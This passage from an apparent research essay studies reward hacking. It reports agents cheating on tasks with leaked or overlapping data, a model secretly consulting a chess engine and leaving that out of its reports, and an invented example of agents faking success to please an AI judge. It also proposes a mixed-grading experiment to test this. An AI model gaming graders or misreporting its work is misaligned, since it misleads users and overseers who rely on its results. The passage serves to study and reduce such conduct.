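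The two judges found cheating in an average of 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from a different developer, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them about as often. The first two had the most trouble with a task whose labels were random, where an honest agent could do no better than guess. One found cheating in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%.

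Half of the runs used a prompt that asked only for a high score, so an agent might have thought the shortcut was allowed. The prompt in the other half included a rule against leaked, duplicated and overlapping data. If the agents had just misunderstood the task, this rule should have stopped most of the cheating, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more. In runs where both judges found cheating, six of the seven agents each showed at least 88% of the time that they recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut. Yet the same agents often did not use a shortcut on tasks of the same design, which is evidence against a fixed aim of maximising the score.

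In a different test, clearer instructions mostly stopped a model from using a chess engine. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model must beat a strong chess program and the instructions describe a test of "your ability". Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the instructions mentioned "your own reasoning" instead, Astra used the engine in only one of ten games and lost the other nine.

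Only a win earned a point, so a model that cared only about the stated score would have kept using the engine. But the new wording also gave Astra a better idea of what the evaluator wanted. Astra may have complied because it respected the instruction or because it expected engine use to count against it. Højmark and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences.

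Hoang found the wording by trying 41 versions of the prompt. Brendan Long replied that this doesn't help users much, because they need to know beforehand that an AI will do what they meant. An ambiguous word is also a weaker explanation for Astra's failure to mention the engine in its final reports. When an agent books flights, it helps to state the limits plainly, but users still need to check whether the agent kept to them.

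*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is right, cheating need not keep rising as models improve. But the decline wouldn't show why models cheat less, since a model that has learned that graders penalise cheating will cheat less for that reason alone. Better average behaviour can also hide serious exceptions. In its review of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its models over time, which it tentatively credits to better training environments. But its audits before release had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

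### Whether mixed grading would help

Adding human graders could weaken reward-seeking, or it could give the agent another grader to please. An invented example shows what the outcome might depend on. Suppose an honest attempt at the flight change earns a reward 35% of the time from either grader, while a convincing but false claim of success earns one 50% of the time from the model judge and 10% of the time from a person.

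| Who scores the runs | Honest attempt | Always faking success | Faking only for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half judge, half people, at random | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.425 |

If the agent can't tell who will score a run, mixing human and AI graders makes honest work the better strategy. If it can tell, perhaps because people score only bookings above a certain price, it does best by faking success for the AI judge and working honestly for people. Sending only the doubtful runs to people could create the same problem, if the agent learns which runs look doubtful. Mixing also doesn't help with anything that neither grader can check, such as a booking record that neither can open.

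Training a model with several kinds of grader might also make a habit of identifying the current grader more useful to it than any trick for pleasing just one. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training but not the source of reward, so they did not test the effect of mixed grading.

Researchers could use that method to test this by training four versions of one agent on the same tasks. One would be rewarded by a model judge, one by people, and two by a mixture of both, with the scorer's identity hidden from one of those two and disclosed to the other. A fifth version, rewarded by well-tested programmed checks, would show how much of any difference comes from more accurate rewards. Because Olmo 3 showed no effect, the starting model should be one that already has some tendency to side with graders.

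After training, the agent would see documents in which two parties' preferences conflict: the judge's and the customer's, the human raters' and the customer's, or the judge's and the raters'. A second copy of each document would reverse the preferences. If mixing weakens reward-seeking, the agent will side with the customer against each grader more often than the versions trained with a single grader do. If mixing only changes which grader the agent serves, the judge will lose influence and the raters will gain it. If the agent sides with whichever grader it expects to face, it will behave differently under the concealed and announced mixtures.

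Each version would have three training runs, with 4,800 agent runs in each. In each mixture, people would score half of the agent runs. At five minutes per agent run, the human scoring would take 2,400 hours in total.
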